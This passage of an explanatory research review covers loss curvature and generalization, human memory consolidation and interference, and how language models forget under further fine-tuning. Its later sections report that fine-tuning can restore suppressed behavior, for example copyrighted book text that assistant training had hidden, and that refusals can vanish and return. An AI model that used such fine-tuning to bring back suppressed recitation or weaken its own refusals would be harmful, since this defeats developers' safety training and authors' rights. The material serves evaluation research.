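Their proof concerns networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$ cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. But the curvature is divided by $\alpha^2$ for the incoming weights and multiplied by $\alpha^2$ for the outgoing ones.

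A network with two weights and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1\theta_2 - 1)^2$ illustrates this. The loss is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1, and its curvature is $\theta_2^2$ along $\theta_1$ and $\theta_1^2$ along $\theta_2$.

| Weights | Output | Curvature along $\theta_1$ | Curvature along $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1 = 1,\ \theta_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta_1 = 10,\ \theta_2 = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

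By making $\alpha$ extreme enough, Dinh and colleagues can turn any minimum with some curvature into an equivalent one that is as sharp as they like. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalize equally well. Raw curvature therefore can't show how well a network generalizes, and comparing the curvature of two models means little unless their weights are on comparable scales.

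The K-FAC edit avoids the simplest version of this problem. Rescaling a whole matrix multiplies all of its curvatures by the same factor, and the edit keeps a fixed share of each matrix's total curvature, so it would keep the same components. But someone could rescale each unit inside a layer by a different amount. In OLMo 2, for example, doubling one unit's weights in the "up" matrix and halving its weights in the "down" matrix leaves the output unchanged. Rescaling units unevenly in this way would change the eigenvectors and their ranking, so the edit could delete different components from a model that behaves identically.

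Developers have little reason to do this deliberately, but ordinary training choices also affect the result. Merullo and colleagues trained image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and found that more decay typically separated memorized images from ordinary ones more sharply. The edit might therefore work less well on a model trained with different settings.

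### Whether flatness predicts generalization

Researchers have responded to the objection with measures that rescaling can't change. Adaptive sharpness, for example, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the two-weight network, this is equivalent to multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight, which gives 1 in all four cases.

Even the corrected measure doesn't predict generalization well. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on modern image and language models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Among 56 image models trained from scratch, adaptive sharpness had a correlation close to zero or negative with error on new images. Across their experiments, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes helped generalization and sometimes hurt it.

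They also tested models on data that differed from the training data, which is closer to what breadth means here. In several cases the sharper models did better, so an evaluator who assumed that flatter models generalize more broadly would have ranked those models in the wrong order.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) offers an explanation. The researchers trained small networks to separate two classes of points, then moved the classes closer together. The networks still classified every new point correctly, but their minima became sharper because a narrower gap requires a more precise boundary. In larger image classifiers, common techniques that improve generalization often led to sharper minima. These techniques included sharpness-aware minimization, which was designed to find flat minima. Sharpness can therefore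 reflect the precision a task requires, which may also be why arithmetic is so easy to damage.

Other work gives more support to flatness as a sign of generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines a measure based on Fisher information that rescaling doesn't affect in theory, although the practical estimate isn't perfectly stable. The measure tracked generalization on two standard small-image datasets. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, combine sharpness with the overall size of the weights, since simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. They prove a limit on the error when both are small, for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The proof covers only simple logical functions of strings of zeros and ones, which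 are much simpler than deciding whether a request is dangerous.

These studies compare whole models, while Merullo and colleagues compare directions within one model. Flatness could therefore help locate memorized text within a model even if it doesn't show which of two models generalizes better. But the evidence that it helps has to come from the edits, because the general link between flatness and generalization is too unreliable to support that claim.

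### Curvature of a single item

The K-FAC edit and the averaging argument both concern large collections of memorized items, but an evaluator often wants to know about one behavior. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a gap between these two levels in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and they sometimes reproduce training images. The researchers measured the curvature of the loss in the input image, not in the weights, so the study is only indirect evidence about the K-FAC edit.

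They trained models on sets of 128 to 10,240 images and checked how often the generated images copied the training images. As training went on, copying and the average curvature over training images rose together. For models trained on faces, the average curvature over held-out images began to diverge from the average over training images around when copying accelerated. A developer could use this divergence as a signal to stop training, without having to generate thousands of images to look for copies. When copying began, the copied images also had higher curvature than the others.

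Once a model was copying heavily, it reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, but an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

Sule and colleagues therefore turned to a version of counterfactual memorization based on how likely the model is to generate a particular image. They proved an upper bound on this score that depends partly on curvature, but the curvature is that of a model trained without the image. Calculating it for a particular image would require retraining, which working with a finished model was supposed to avoid.

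## What memory research says about consolidation and interference

Brain injury can damage a person's memories, somewhat as deleting weights can damage a model's. Learning new material can also disrupt old memories, much as further training can disrupt what a model learned earlier. Psychologists and neurologists have studied both effects for more than a century, so they have much evidence about which memories last and whether those are the general ones.

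### Consolidation

In 1900 the German psychologists Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker reported that people remembered a set of material less well if they studied a second set afterwards. Memory for the first set was worse when the second came 17 seconds later than when it came six minutes later. They concluded that a new memory is fragile and needs time to stabilize, a process they called consolidation.

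Later experiments support the idea, though the effects are often small. *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026) pooled 142 results from 51 studies that compared quiet rest after learning with a demanding task. Rest improved later memory by 1.18 standard deviations in people with amnesia, 0.57 in healthy older adults and 0.20 in other adults. The figure for amnesia may be too high, because the pattern of results suggested that some unfavorable studies went unpublished.

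*The role of sleep for memory consolidation* describes an experiment that tested stability more directly. Volunteers learned word pairs such as "blanket–village", then either stayed awake for 12 hours or had a night's sleep during that time. Half of them then learned conflicting pairs such as "blanket–rubber". Sleep improved recall of the original pairs in both halves, but it helped more among those who had learned the conflicting pairs. This suggests that sleep made the memories more stable, because only keeping new experiences away should have left them just as vulnerable to the conflicting pairs afterwards.

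A slower kind of consolidation takes years. In 1881 the French psychologist Théodule Ribot described how injury and disease tend to destroy recent memories and spare old ones. *Memory Consolidation* (Squire, Genzel and colleagues, 2015) reviews modern evidence for this pattern. In one study, six patients with damage limited to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, answered questions about 250 news events from the previous 50 years. Their memory loss reached back only a few years before the damage. The usual explanation is systems consolidation, in which the hippocampus gradually guides changes in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, until a memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

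Researchers disagree about which memories can survive damage to the hippocampus. According to multiple-trace theory, detailed memories of personal events always need the hippocampus, and only a more general, fact-like version becomes independent of it. Squire and colleagues doubt this. They cite five patients with damage to the hippocampus or the region around it who described events from early life in as much detail as healthy people did. The patients said they remembered 87% of these events, rather than just knowing they had happened, compared with 80% for the healthy group. Other patients have produced fewer details, possibly because their damage extended further. If multiple-trace theory is right, a memory's survival after hippocampal damage is good evidence that it is general, but the evidence is weak if Squire and colleagues are right, because memories of particular episodes can survive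 too.

### Interference and savings

The effect that Müller and Pilzecker found is called retroactive interference, and psychologists usually study it with word pairs. A volunteer learns "knee–bone", later learns "knee–bend", and then tries to recall the first answer. Researchers compare this with recall of pairs whose cue did not appear in the second list. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* confirmed that people recall fewer of the first answers as they practice the second list, even if they had learned the first list perfectly.

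Later work showed that the similarity of the two sets matters a great deal, although Müller and Pilzecker had thought it made no difference. In 1949 the American psychologist Charles Osgood combined the findings into a graph, which Arnould's *transfer and retroaction surface* describes as three-dimensional. It relates the effect on memory to the similarity of the cues and the similarity of the responses. After someone learns the pair "knee–bone", practicing the same response to a similar cue should help, practicing a very different response to "knee" should do the most harm, and practicing an unrelated pair should have little effect.

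Similarity between tasks can help new learning and harm old learning at the same time. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, had people and artificial networks learn one rule-based task, then another, and then return to the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks learned the second more easily but did worse on the first when they returned to it. The networks had reused what they learned for the first task and partly overwritten it. One group of people carried over more to the new task and also had more interference. This complicates the stability hypothesis, because knowledge that a learner applies more widely may be more exposed to later changes.

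A memory may still exist when someone fails to recall it. Two early studies described in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* found less retroactive interference a day or two after learning than immediately afterwards. This suggests the newer answers had been blocking some of the older ones without destroying them.

Relearning offers another way to detect a hidden memory. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how long it took him to learn them again. If the first learning takes time $L$ and relearning after a delay $t$ takes $L_t$, the savings are

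$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L}.$$

Ebbinghaus found savings of about 34% when he relearned lists after one day, meaning that a list that first took 1,270 seconds to learn would take 842 seconds to relearn. After 31 days he still saved 21%.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, show why this is a useful quantity. Suppose that memory strength grows at a steady rate $\nu$ during study, and that a fraction $f(t)$ of it remains after the delay. Relearning has to restore the original strength, so

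$$\nu L = \nu L f(t) + \nu L_t, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Q(t) = f(t).$$

Savings then equal the fraction of the memory that survived, however strong it was at first. This assumes steady learning, which fits Ebbinghaus's data well but may not hold elsewhere. Practice also makes people faster at memorizing any syllables, so Ebbinghaus practiced for a long time before measuring.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with Dros as the only subject. His results were close to Ebbinghaus's up to two days, but after 31 days he saved only 4%, or 14% after a correction for his slower learning later in the study. One possible reason is that he learned all the 31-day lists within a short period but spread out the others.

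### Memory for wording and for gist

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, draws a distinction similar to the one between reciting and generalizing. It proposes that people store two separate records of an experience at the same time: a verbatim trace of surface details, such as exact words, and a gist trace of the meaning. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* illustrates this with a list containing "pine", "oak" and "willow". Someone with a good verbatim trace can say that "maple" was not on the list, while someone who remembers only that the list named trees may wrongly accept it. According to the theory, verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces.

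*Time-driven effects on processing grammatical agreement* summarizes a classic experiment by Jacqueline Sachs that showed how quickly memory for wording can fade. Participants read passages with sentences such as "A wealthy manufacturer, Mathew Bolton, sought out the young inventor". When tested immediately, they noticed changes of any kind. Four seconds later, they could no longer detect that "wealthy" had become "rich" or that the word order had changed. Even after 80 seconds, they could still detect, at better than chance, a change that made the inventor seek out the manufacturer.

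In *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022) tested volunteers' memory over a month for two very short stories they had listened to, including one about a father and son whose bicycle brakes fail. The researchers gave up to 12 points for the main events and up to 12 for minor details, such as the boy sitting on the handlebars. In one experiment, 87 people recalled the stories immediately and a month later. In another, 79 people also recalled them after three days.

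| | Immediate score | Score after a month | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main events, no test in between | 9.90 | 5.63 | 57% |
| Details, no test in between | 6.98 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Main events, extra test after three days | 9.97 | 8.12 | 81% |
| Details, extra test after three days | 6.36 | 3.08 | 48% |

In both experiments, people retained more of the main events than of the details, as the theory predicts. But a single extra test roughly doubled the share of details they retained, to nearly the share of main events they retained without the extra test. Someone who knew only how well a memory had lasted could therefore easily mistake a practiced detail for an unpracticed main event.

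Gist doesn't always outlast detail. *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting* found no overall difference in how fast the two faded after adjusting for their different starting levels. Whichever one the prompt concerned lasted better. The details in the study's stories are not the same as exact wording, so Sachs's experiment is a closer test of verbatim memory, though it covers only about a minute.

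Forgetting may even cause generalization. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* suggests that when a memory loses information tied to one situation, it may become easier to apply in others.

### Fast and slow learning

Artificial networks can forget far more abruptly than people do. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the problems that include a 2, and it soon could no longer answer the earlier ones. At first it got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a version of the word-pair experiment, the network also forgot much more than people do.

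This happens because the same weights hold both sets of answers. Training on the second set lowers the loss on that set alone, so it can change weights that the first set's answers depend on.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain uses two learning systems to keep new learning from overwriting old knowledge. In their complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes, while the neocortex slowly learns the structure that many episodes share. The hippocampus later replays its memories to the neocortex, mixed with other experiences, so that the neocortex can add new knowledge without losing the old. In one simulation, a neural network already trained on facts about birds and fish was taught that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. Training it on the penguin alone was fast but damaged its earlier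 learning about other animals, while mixing the penguin with the older facts caused little damage.

The division between the hippocampus and the neocortex may be less sharp in real brains. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* cites recent research suggesting that the hippocampus can do some abstraction itself. McClelland later revised the theory because the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned.

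Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, asked which memories the slow system should take in. Their model has a "teacher" that stands for the environment, a "notebook" for the hippocampus and a "student" for the neocortex. The teacher produces an outcome $y$ from an input $x$, with some random noise. The notebook stores $P$ of these examples exactly and replays them to the student, which learns weights $w$ and predicts $w \cdot x$. The student can aim to minimize its error on stored experiences or on possible future ones:

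$$E_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2, \qquad E_{\text{generalization}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot x)^2\big].$$

Without noise, more replay made the student better at both reproducing past experiences and making predictions. With moderate noise, it kept getting better at reproducing past experiences, but after a point its predictions got worse because it was learning the noise. With heavy noise, any replay could make predictions worse. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps it generalize. For example, a girl who spends a day at a lake should consolidate the fact that fresh strawberries taste sweet, but not the coincidence that her father's shirt matched their color. She may still remember the shirt, but that memory would always depend on her hippocampus.

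When the researchers disabled the notebook to imitate hippocampal damage, the student kept memories of predictable relationships and lost much of the rest. Of the theories discussed here, this one most directly supports the stability hypothesis, because the memories that survived the damage tended to be the ones that allowed good predictions.

However, the result depends on consolidation stopping at the right time. When the researchers let replay continue without limit, the student eventually reproduced all the stored experiences, including their noise, without the notebook, and it generalized poorly in noisy environments. Those memories were just as durable, so durability no longer indicated useful learning.

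In Sun and colleagues' model, generalization means predicting new experiences from the same environment, which is narrower than applying to many questions. They count "Paris is the capital of France" as fully predictable because it is always true, so the brain should consolidate it even though it answers only one question. Their theory can explain why some amnesic patients lose only recent memories and others lose old ones too, but only by making assumptions about how predictable the material was in each study, and they call this match inconclusive. They also note that if the brain judges predictability by frequency, it could consolidate misinformation it encounters often.

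### Predictions for a stability test

Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people tend to forget exact wording sooner than meaning. If language models are similar, a small disturbance should remove the exact wording of a trained response before its meaning, so an evaluator could score the two separately. Suppose a model drops its stock apology after some further training but still declines dangerous requests. The refusals evidently didn't depend on that apology, though they could still depend on words in the request.

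Research on interference predicts that the content of further training matters as much as the amount. Training a model on recipes should hardly affect its refusals, because the prompts and responses are both unrelated to them. Training it to comply with requests that resemble dangerous ones should weaken its refusals much more. Anyone reporting a stability score therefore needs to state how much new material the model was trained on and how similar it was to the old.

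An evaluator could use savings to check for traces of a refusal that has disappeared, by retraining the model to refuse and comparing the number of examples it needs with the number needed by a similar model that never learned to refuse. If the first model needs far fewer, some trace of the original training probably remained.

Age alone evidently doesn't protect a memory in a language model, perhaps because nothing replays it. In the *HUBBLE* experiments, models did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining. If models followed Ribot's pattern, behaviors learned early would survive best, and safety training would be at a disadvantage because it usually comes late.

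### Limits of the analogy

Like a childhood phone number, verses learned at school or a typist's skill on one keyboard layout can last for decades and remain narrow. Repetition can strengthen such memories even after someone has mastered the material. Figures from Ebbinghaus that Murre and Chessa reproduce show how long he took to relearn a set of lists the day after repeating it a fixed number of times:

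| Repetitions on the first day | Relearning time the next day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 seconds |
| 16 | 1,078 seconds |
| 32 | 863 seconds |
| 64 | 454 seconds |

Ebbinghaus needed about 32 repetitions to learn his lists of nonsense syllables, so when he repeated them 64 times, about half the repetitions came after he could already recite them. The extra practice made the memory much more durable but no broader, since the syllables were still meaningless. People also usually remember material longer if they spread their study over several days than if they do it all at once. The durability of a memory can therefore depend as much on the schedule of practice as on the kind of thing learned.

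The brain's two learning systems have no direct counterpart in a standard transformer. A model can use the text in its current conversation as a temporary store. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this store to working memory and distinguishes it from the weights, where it measures forgetting. But training stores both memorized passages and general rules in one set of weights, through the same process. No separate system holds the episodes and passes on only the useful patterns, so Sun and colleagues' explanation of why durable memories are general doesn't apply. Developers can imitate replay by mixing old examples into new training, but they choose which examples to repeat, so a behavior may last simply because they kept training the model on it.

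## Training further: what fades, what returns and what lasts

Further training on a behavior can preserve it, so training the model on other material should show how well the behavior lasts on its own. This experiment resembles the studies of interference in people, with fine-tuning in place of a second list of words. Under the stability hypothesis, memorized text should fade before general skills do, but several experiments have found the opposite.

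### How the test works

The tester fine-tunes the model on other data and stops at intervals to measure how much of the behavior survives. The learning rate sets the size of each step, which is one adjustment of the weights, so the same number of steps can be a mild disturbance or a severe one. It therefore helps to record how far the weights have moved:

$$d(t) = \frac{\lVert\theta_t - \theta_0\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert},$$

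where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps.

A drop in the behavior can mean suppression, where the internal structure that produced it remains, or erasure, where that structure is gone. To tell these apart, researchers look for traces of the behavior in the model's internal activity, or retrain the model on the behavior and measure how much less training it needs than it did the first time.

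How much a model forgets also depends on factors unrelated to how it learned the behavior. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines several, including spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a small model trained on a huge amount of text has little room for anything new. When the researchers pretrained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, the models with longer pretraining forgot more English. Among models with the same initial skill at English, larger ones forgot less. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting, though the model then needed more steps to learn Spanish.

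Replay, which mixes text like the old training data into the new, had a larger effect than model size. In one experiment, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to do a second kind of addition. It completely lost each earlier skill without replay, but lost none when the researchers mixed in old-style problems that the model had generated before each new task. The model had learned the same skills either way, so whether they lasted depended on how the later training was done.

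Two models' stability scores are therefore hard to compare unless the models match in size, pretraining, learning rate and fine-tuning data. Comparing two behaviors within one model avoids much of this difficulty because both are subject to the same training.

### Suppression comes before erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated suppression from erasure by using an artificial grammar whose rules they knew completely. Each string starts as one symbol, and rules replace every symbol with a pair in each of four rounds, producing 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each level had 24 possible symbols, and each symbol had six interchangeable rules, like different ways to express one idea.

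The researchers trained small transformers on this grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. They added no explicit penalty for using the other three.

The models must have learned rules here, because there were far too many strings to memorize. Each string comes from one choice among 24 symbols and 15 choices among six rules, so the grammar allows $24 \times 6^{15}$ strings, or about 11 trillion. Each model trained on 128 million of them, about one in 88,000.

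Before fine-tuning, half of the rules in the models' output were ones the researchers were about to delete. During fine-tuning, this share quickly fell to nearly zero. Rules at the lowest level, which produce the tokens themselves, disappeared first, and those at the top last. The time rules took to disappear was roughly proportional to $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of rules kept per symbol and $\ell$ is the level. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher-level rules last longer because they have a weaker statistical connection to any single token, so each training step suppresses them less. They acknowledge that their theory fully covers only the lowest level.

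The internal structure lasted much longer. To measure it, the researchers took a string, replaced one of the kept rules with a deleted rule for the same symbol, and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. A similarity near 1 meant that the model still treated the two rules as equivalent. The similarity stayed near 1 after the deleted rules had vanished from the output, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could also use deleted rules in a text to predict what came next.

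Prompting would not have revealed this. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a string containing deleted rules, it almost always completed the second half with kept rules. A tester who saw only the output could have concluded that the deleted rules were gone.

### Why erasure takes longer

The researchers explain the difference by how the weights move. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its adjustments so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and it travels only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to travel a distance $D$ is therefore

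$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}.$$

If suppression comes from a steady push and erasure from random drift, cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take ten times as long and erasure a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, and both predictions held.

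Two more experiments support this account. In one, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering a token's probability once that probability was already very low. Use of the deleted rules then leveled off at a low value, but the internal structure decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression didn't erase it. In the other, they added a pull toward the original weights. A strong enough pull preserved the structure for the whole run, yet the deleted rules disappeared from the output just as quickly.

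The learning rate therefore affects the result of a stability test, even if the tester always stops training when the behavior disappears. By these formulas, the random drift at that point is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. With a tenth of the learning rate, the model would drift only about a third as far, so more of the suppressed behavior's structure should remain.

A similar separation appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped producing French, but its ability to distinguish coherent French sentences from the same words in random order began to decline only after about step 100. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they used Turkish in place of French.

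The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single formatting style, and found a similar separation only in some cases. All these experiments also narrowed the training data without adding anything that conflicted with the model's earlier training. Fine-tuning on new rules produced a different pattern, which Luo and colleagues have not fully analyzed.

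The fast suppression is the more damaging result for the stability hypothesis. The deleted rules were as general as the ones that survived, and the model could use them in strings it had never seen. They disappeared from its output because the new data no longer contained them.

### What relearning shows

The savings test worked well for the bilingual model. When Luo and colleagues returned to bilingual training after 100 steps of English, the model's French recovered almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took nearly as long as learning French took for a model that had trained only on English.

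Relearning was harder to interpret in the artificial grammar. When rules at the upper three levels had been suppressed but not yet erased, the model relearned them faster than an untrained model could learn them, which is the expected savings effect. But relearning began to slow while the internal structure was still intact, because continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and retraining had to reverse this first. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence of erasure, though these comparisons came from only one trained model.

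Relearning tests have another weakness. If a model practices the same facts that it is later tested on, it may simply be learning them again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this by retraining on some facts and testing on others. Their experiment had four stages:

1. They pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthday, university and employer.
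2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about these people, until it got nearly all of them right.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10%.
4. They took saved versions of the model from throughout stage 3, retrained each on questions about half of the original people for a single pass, and tested it on the other half.

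Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the version from the end of stage 3. One pass through questions about 50,000 people is a fair amount of training, but it did not supply those answers, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting. They had noticed similar losses and recoveries in a chat model's refusals.

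Their explanation is that the first 150 steps undid what they call task alignment, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. (The term is unrelated to alignment in the safety sense.) Those steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had. Much of the damage seemed to involve the layers closest to the input. Freezing these layers during stage 3 raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while no other method they compared got above 22%. Even with the layers frozen, the model lost over half of its original performance.

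This result also conflicts with the stability hypothesis. The individual facts the model had learned were narrow, since each concerned one person. The ability to retrieve facts in answer to questions was broad, since practicing it on half the people restored it for the other half. Yet this ability stopped working within 150 steps, while the facts survived almost completely.

### Rote text that survives

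Copyrighted books show how durable recited text can be. Developers train chatbots not to reproduce long passages, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training removes the passages from the model or only hides them. The paper measured how much of a book a model could reproduce in runs of at least five consecutive words. The standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each book across 81 books, and no run was longer than 26 words.

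They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other large models on novels by one author and tested them on books by others. The three models covered an average of 48.5% of each book. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for one model on all 81 books and the second is for three models on 51 books.

Coverage can also exaggerate how much a model recites, because short runs of common words match by chance. About 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. As estimates of chance, coverage was 0.9% between pairs of unrelated books and 11.1% between the fine-tuned models' output for one book and an unrelated book. The standard GPT-4o's 7.4% is therefore no sign of memorization, but 48.5% is well above chance. Chance also can't explain the longest passages, some of which ran to more than 460 words. The fine-tuned GPT-4o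 reproduced over two-thirds of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

The new training data did not contain the test books, so the text must have come from earlier training. Another control supports this. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on the modern author, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led to almost no long quotations. Liu and colleagues suggest that Woolf's novels worked because they were almost certainly in the pretraining data too. This comparison used only one test book.

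The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Llama 3.1, because its developer released versions from before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The 405-billion-weight model covered up to 92% of a book before that training and 10.5% to 24.5% afterwards. Fine-tuning on novels brought coverage back to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so a tester who examined only the assistant would have wrongly judged the text mostly forgotten.

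The text probably lasted partly because it was repeated in the training data. The models reproduced more text from books with more reader ratings online (correlation 0.70), and popular books are likely to appear more often in training data, both whole and in quotations. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), drawing on work by Huang, Yang and Potts, describes another possible reason, which is that a memorized paragraph has no single location in the network. Many different words in the prompt can trigger parts of it, and the model fills the gaps using its general language ability. Removing the paragraph completely could therefore require damaging abilities that the model uses for other tasks.

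In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tried to remove memorized text from a model with 125 million weights. Given the start of any of 442 paragraphs from its training data, the model could reproduce the next 50 tokens without error. They trained it to make those continuations less likely while trying to keep its continuations of other paragraphs the same. They found the memorized continuations harder to unlearn than others, and had trouble removing them without also changing the others.

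Memorized text resisted unlearning but could still be removed. Ten steps of training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more memorized text and did less damage to other text than training all the weights. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work. Some of the resistance may also arise because the model gives memorized tokens probabilities close to 1, which shrinks their gradients and slows the first steps of unlearning.

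### Memories that reappear

Text can also return without any retraining on it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed passages that appeared only once, early in training, for two models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. At regular intervals, they gave each model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the true next 64 tokens. Neither model memorized most of the passages, but the memorized ones showed no overall tendency to fade. Some seemed to vanish and later came back without further training on them.

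The researchers suspected that the missing passages were still in the weights. They chose passages that the model got badly wrong at step 10,000 but reproduced almost exactly at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They then made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, adding a little random noise to every weight in each copy. For many of these passages, at least one noisy copy came close to the true text.

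Picking the best of 200 attempts could produce a false success, so the experiment needed controls. The same procedure failed on passages the model had trained on but never memorized, and on passages it had not yet trained on. Generating 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness also failed to recover the hidden passages reliably. The noise therefore seems to have revealed text that was already stored. This small disturbance made recitation more likely, which is the opposite of the effect a stability test relies on.

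It is less certain that one exposure was enough. The researchers excluded passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but looser variants of the remaining passages could still have been in the training data. Two of the examples they print are an automatic message from an online help channel and a blog's legal disclaimer, and both kinds of text recur with small changes.

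In the *HUBBLE* experiments, by contrast, models did not retain text inserted only early in training. Those experiments measured average effects, while Duan and colleagues concentrated on the unusual passages that models did retain. Most text that appears once in training is probably lost, but a model's failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that the passage is gone. Duan and colleagues found that measuring the loss on a passage is a simpler check than adding noise. The hidden passages had much lower losses than the others, even while the model's output was wrong.

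### General solutions that turn into memorized ones

A network can lose a general solution during further training even when the new data are fully consistent with that solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted this from a theory of how networks come to generalize, and then observed it.

Their starting point was grokking, a pattern that Power and colleagues reported in 2021. A small network first memorizes its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, it starts to get the new ones right as well. This is puzzling because the network already got every training example right, so there seemed to be nothing more to learn.

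Varma and colleagues explain it with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the first term keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which usually requires larger weights. The second term makes larger weights costly. Suppose the network contains two circuits that both give the right answers to the training examples, one by memorizing them and the other by applying a general rule. Training will favor the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that achieves the same confidence with smaller weights.

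Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A general rule works for any number of examples without changing, so its cost stays the same. Memorization has to store something extra for almost every new example, so its cost rises. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which the rule costs 100 units and memorization costs one unit per example:

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general rule | Favored solution |
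|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100 | Memorizing |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | General rule |

The crossover point, here 100 examples, is the critical dataset size. Grokking occurs with datasets well above this size, as long as the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist, and one of the researchers' networks settled at 83% accuracy on new examples.

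The theory also implies that a network can go from generalizing back to memorizing. If a network has learned the general rule from 1,000 examples and then continues training on only 20 of them, the rule still gives the right answer to all 20, but memorizing them is now more efficient. Training should therefore gradually make the network rely less on the rule and more on memorized answers. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. When they took a network that had grokked and continued training it on a much smaller dataset, it again performed poorly on new examples.

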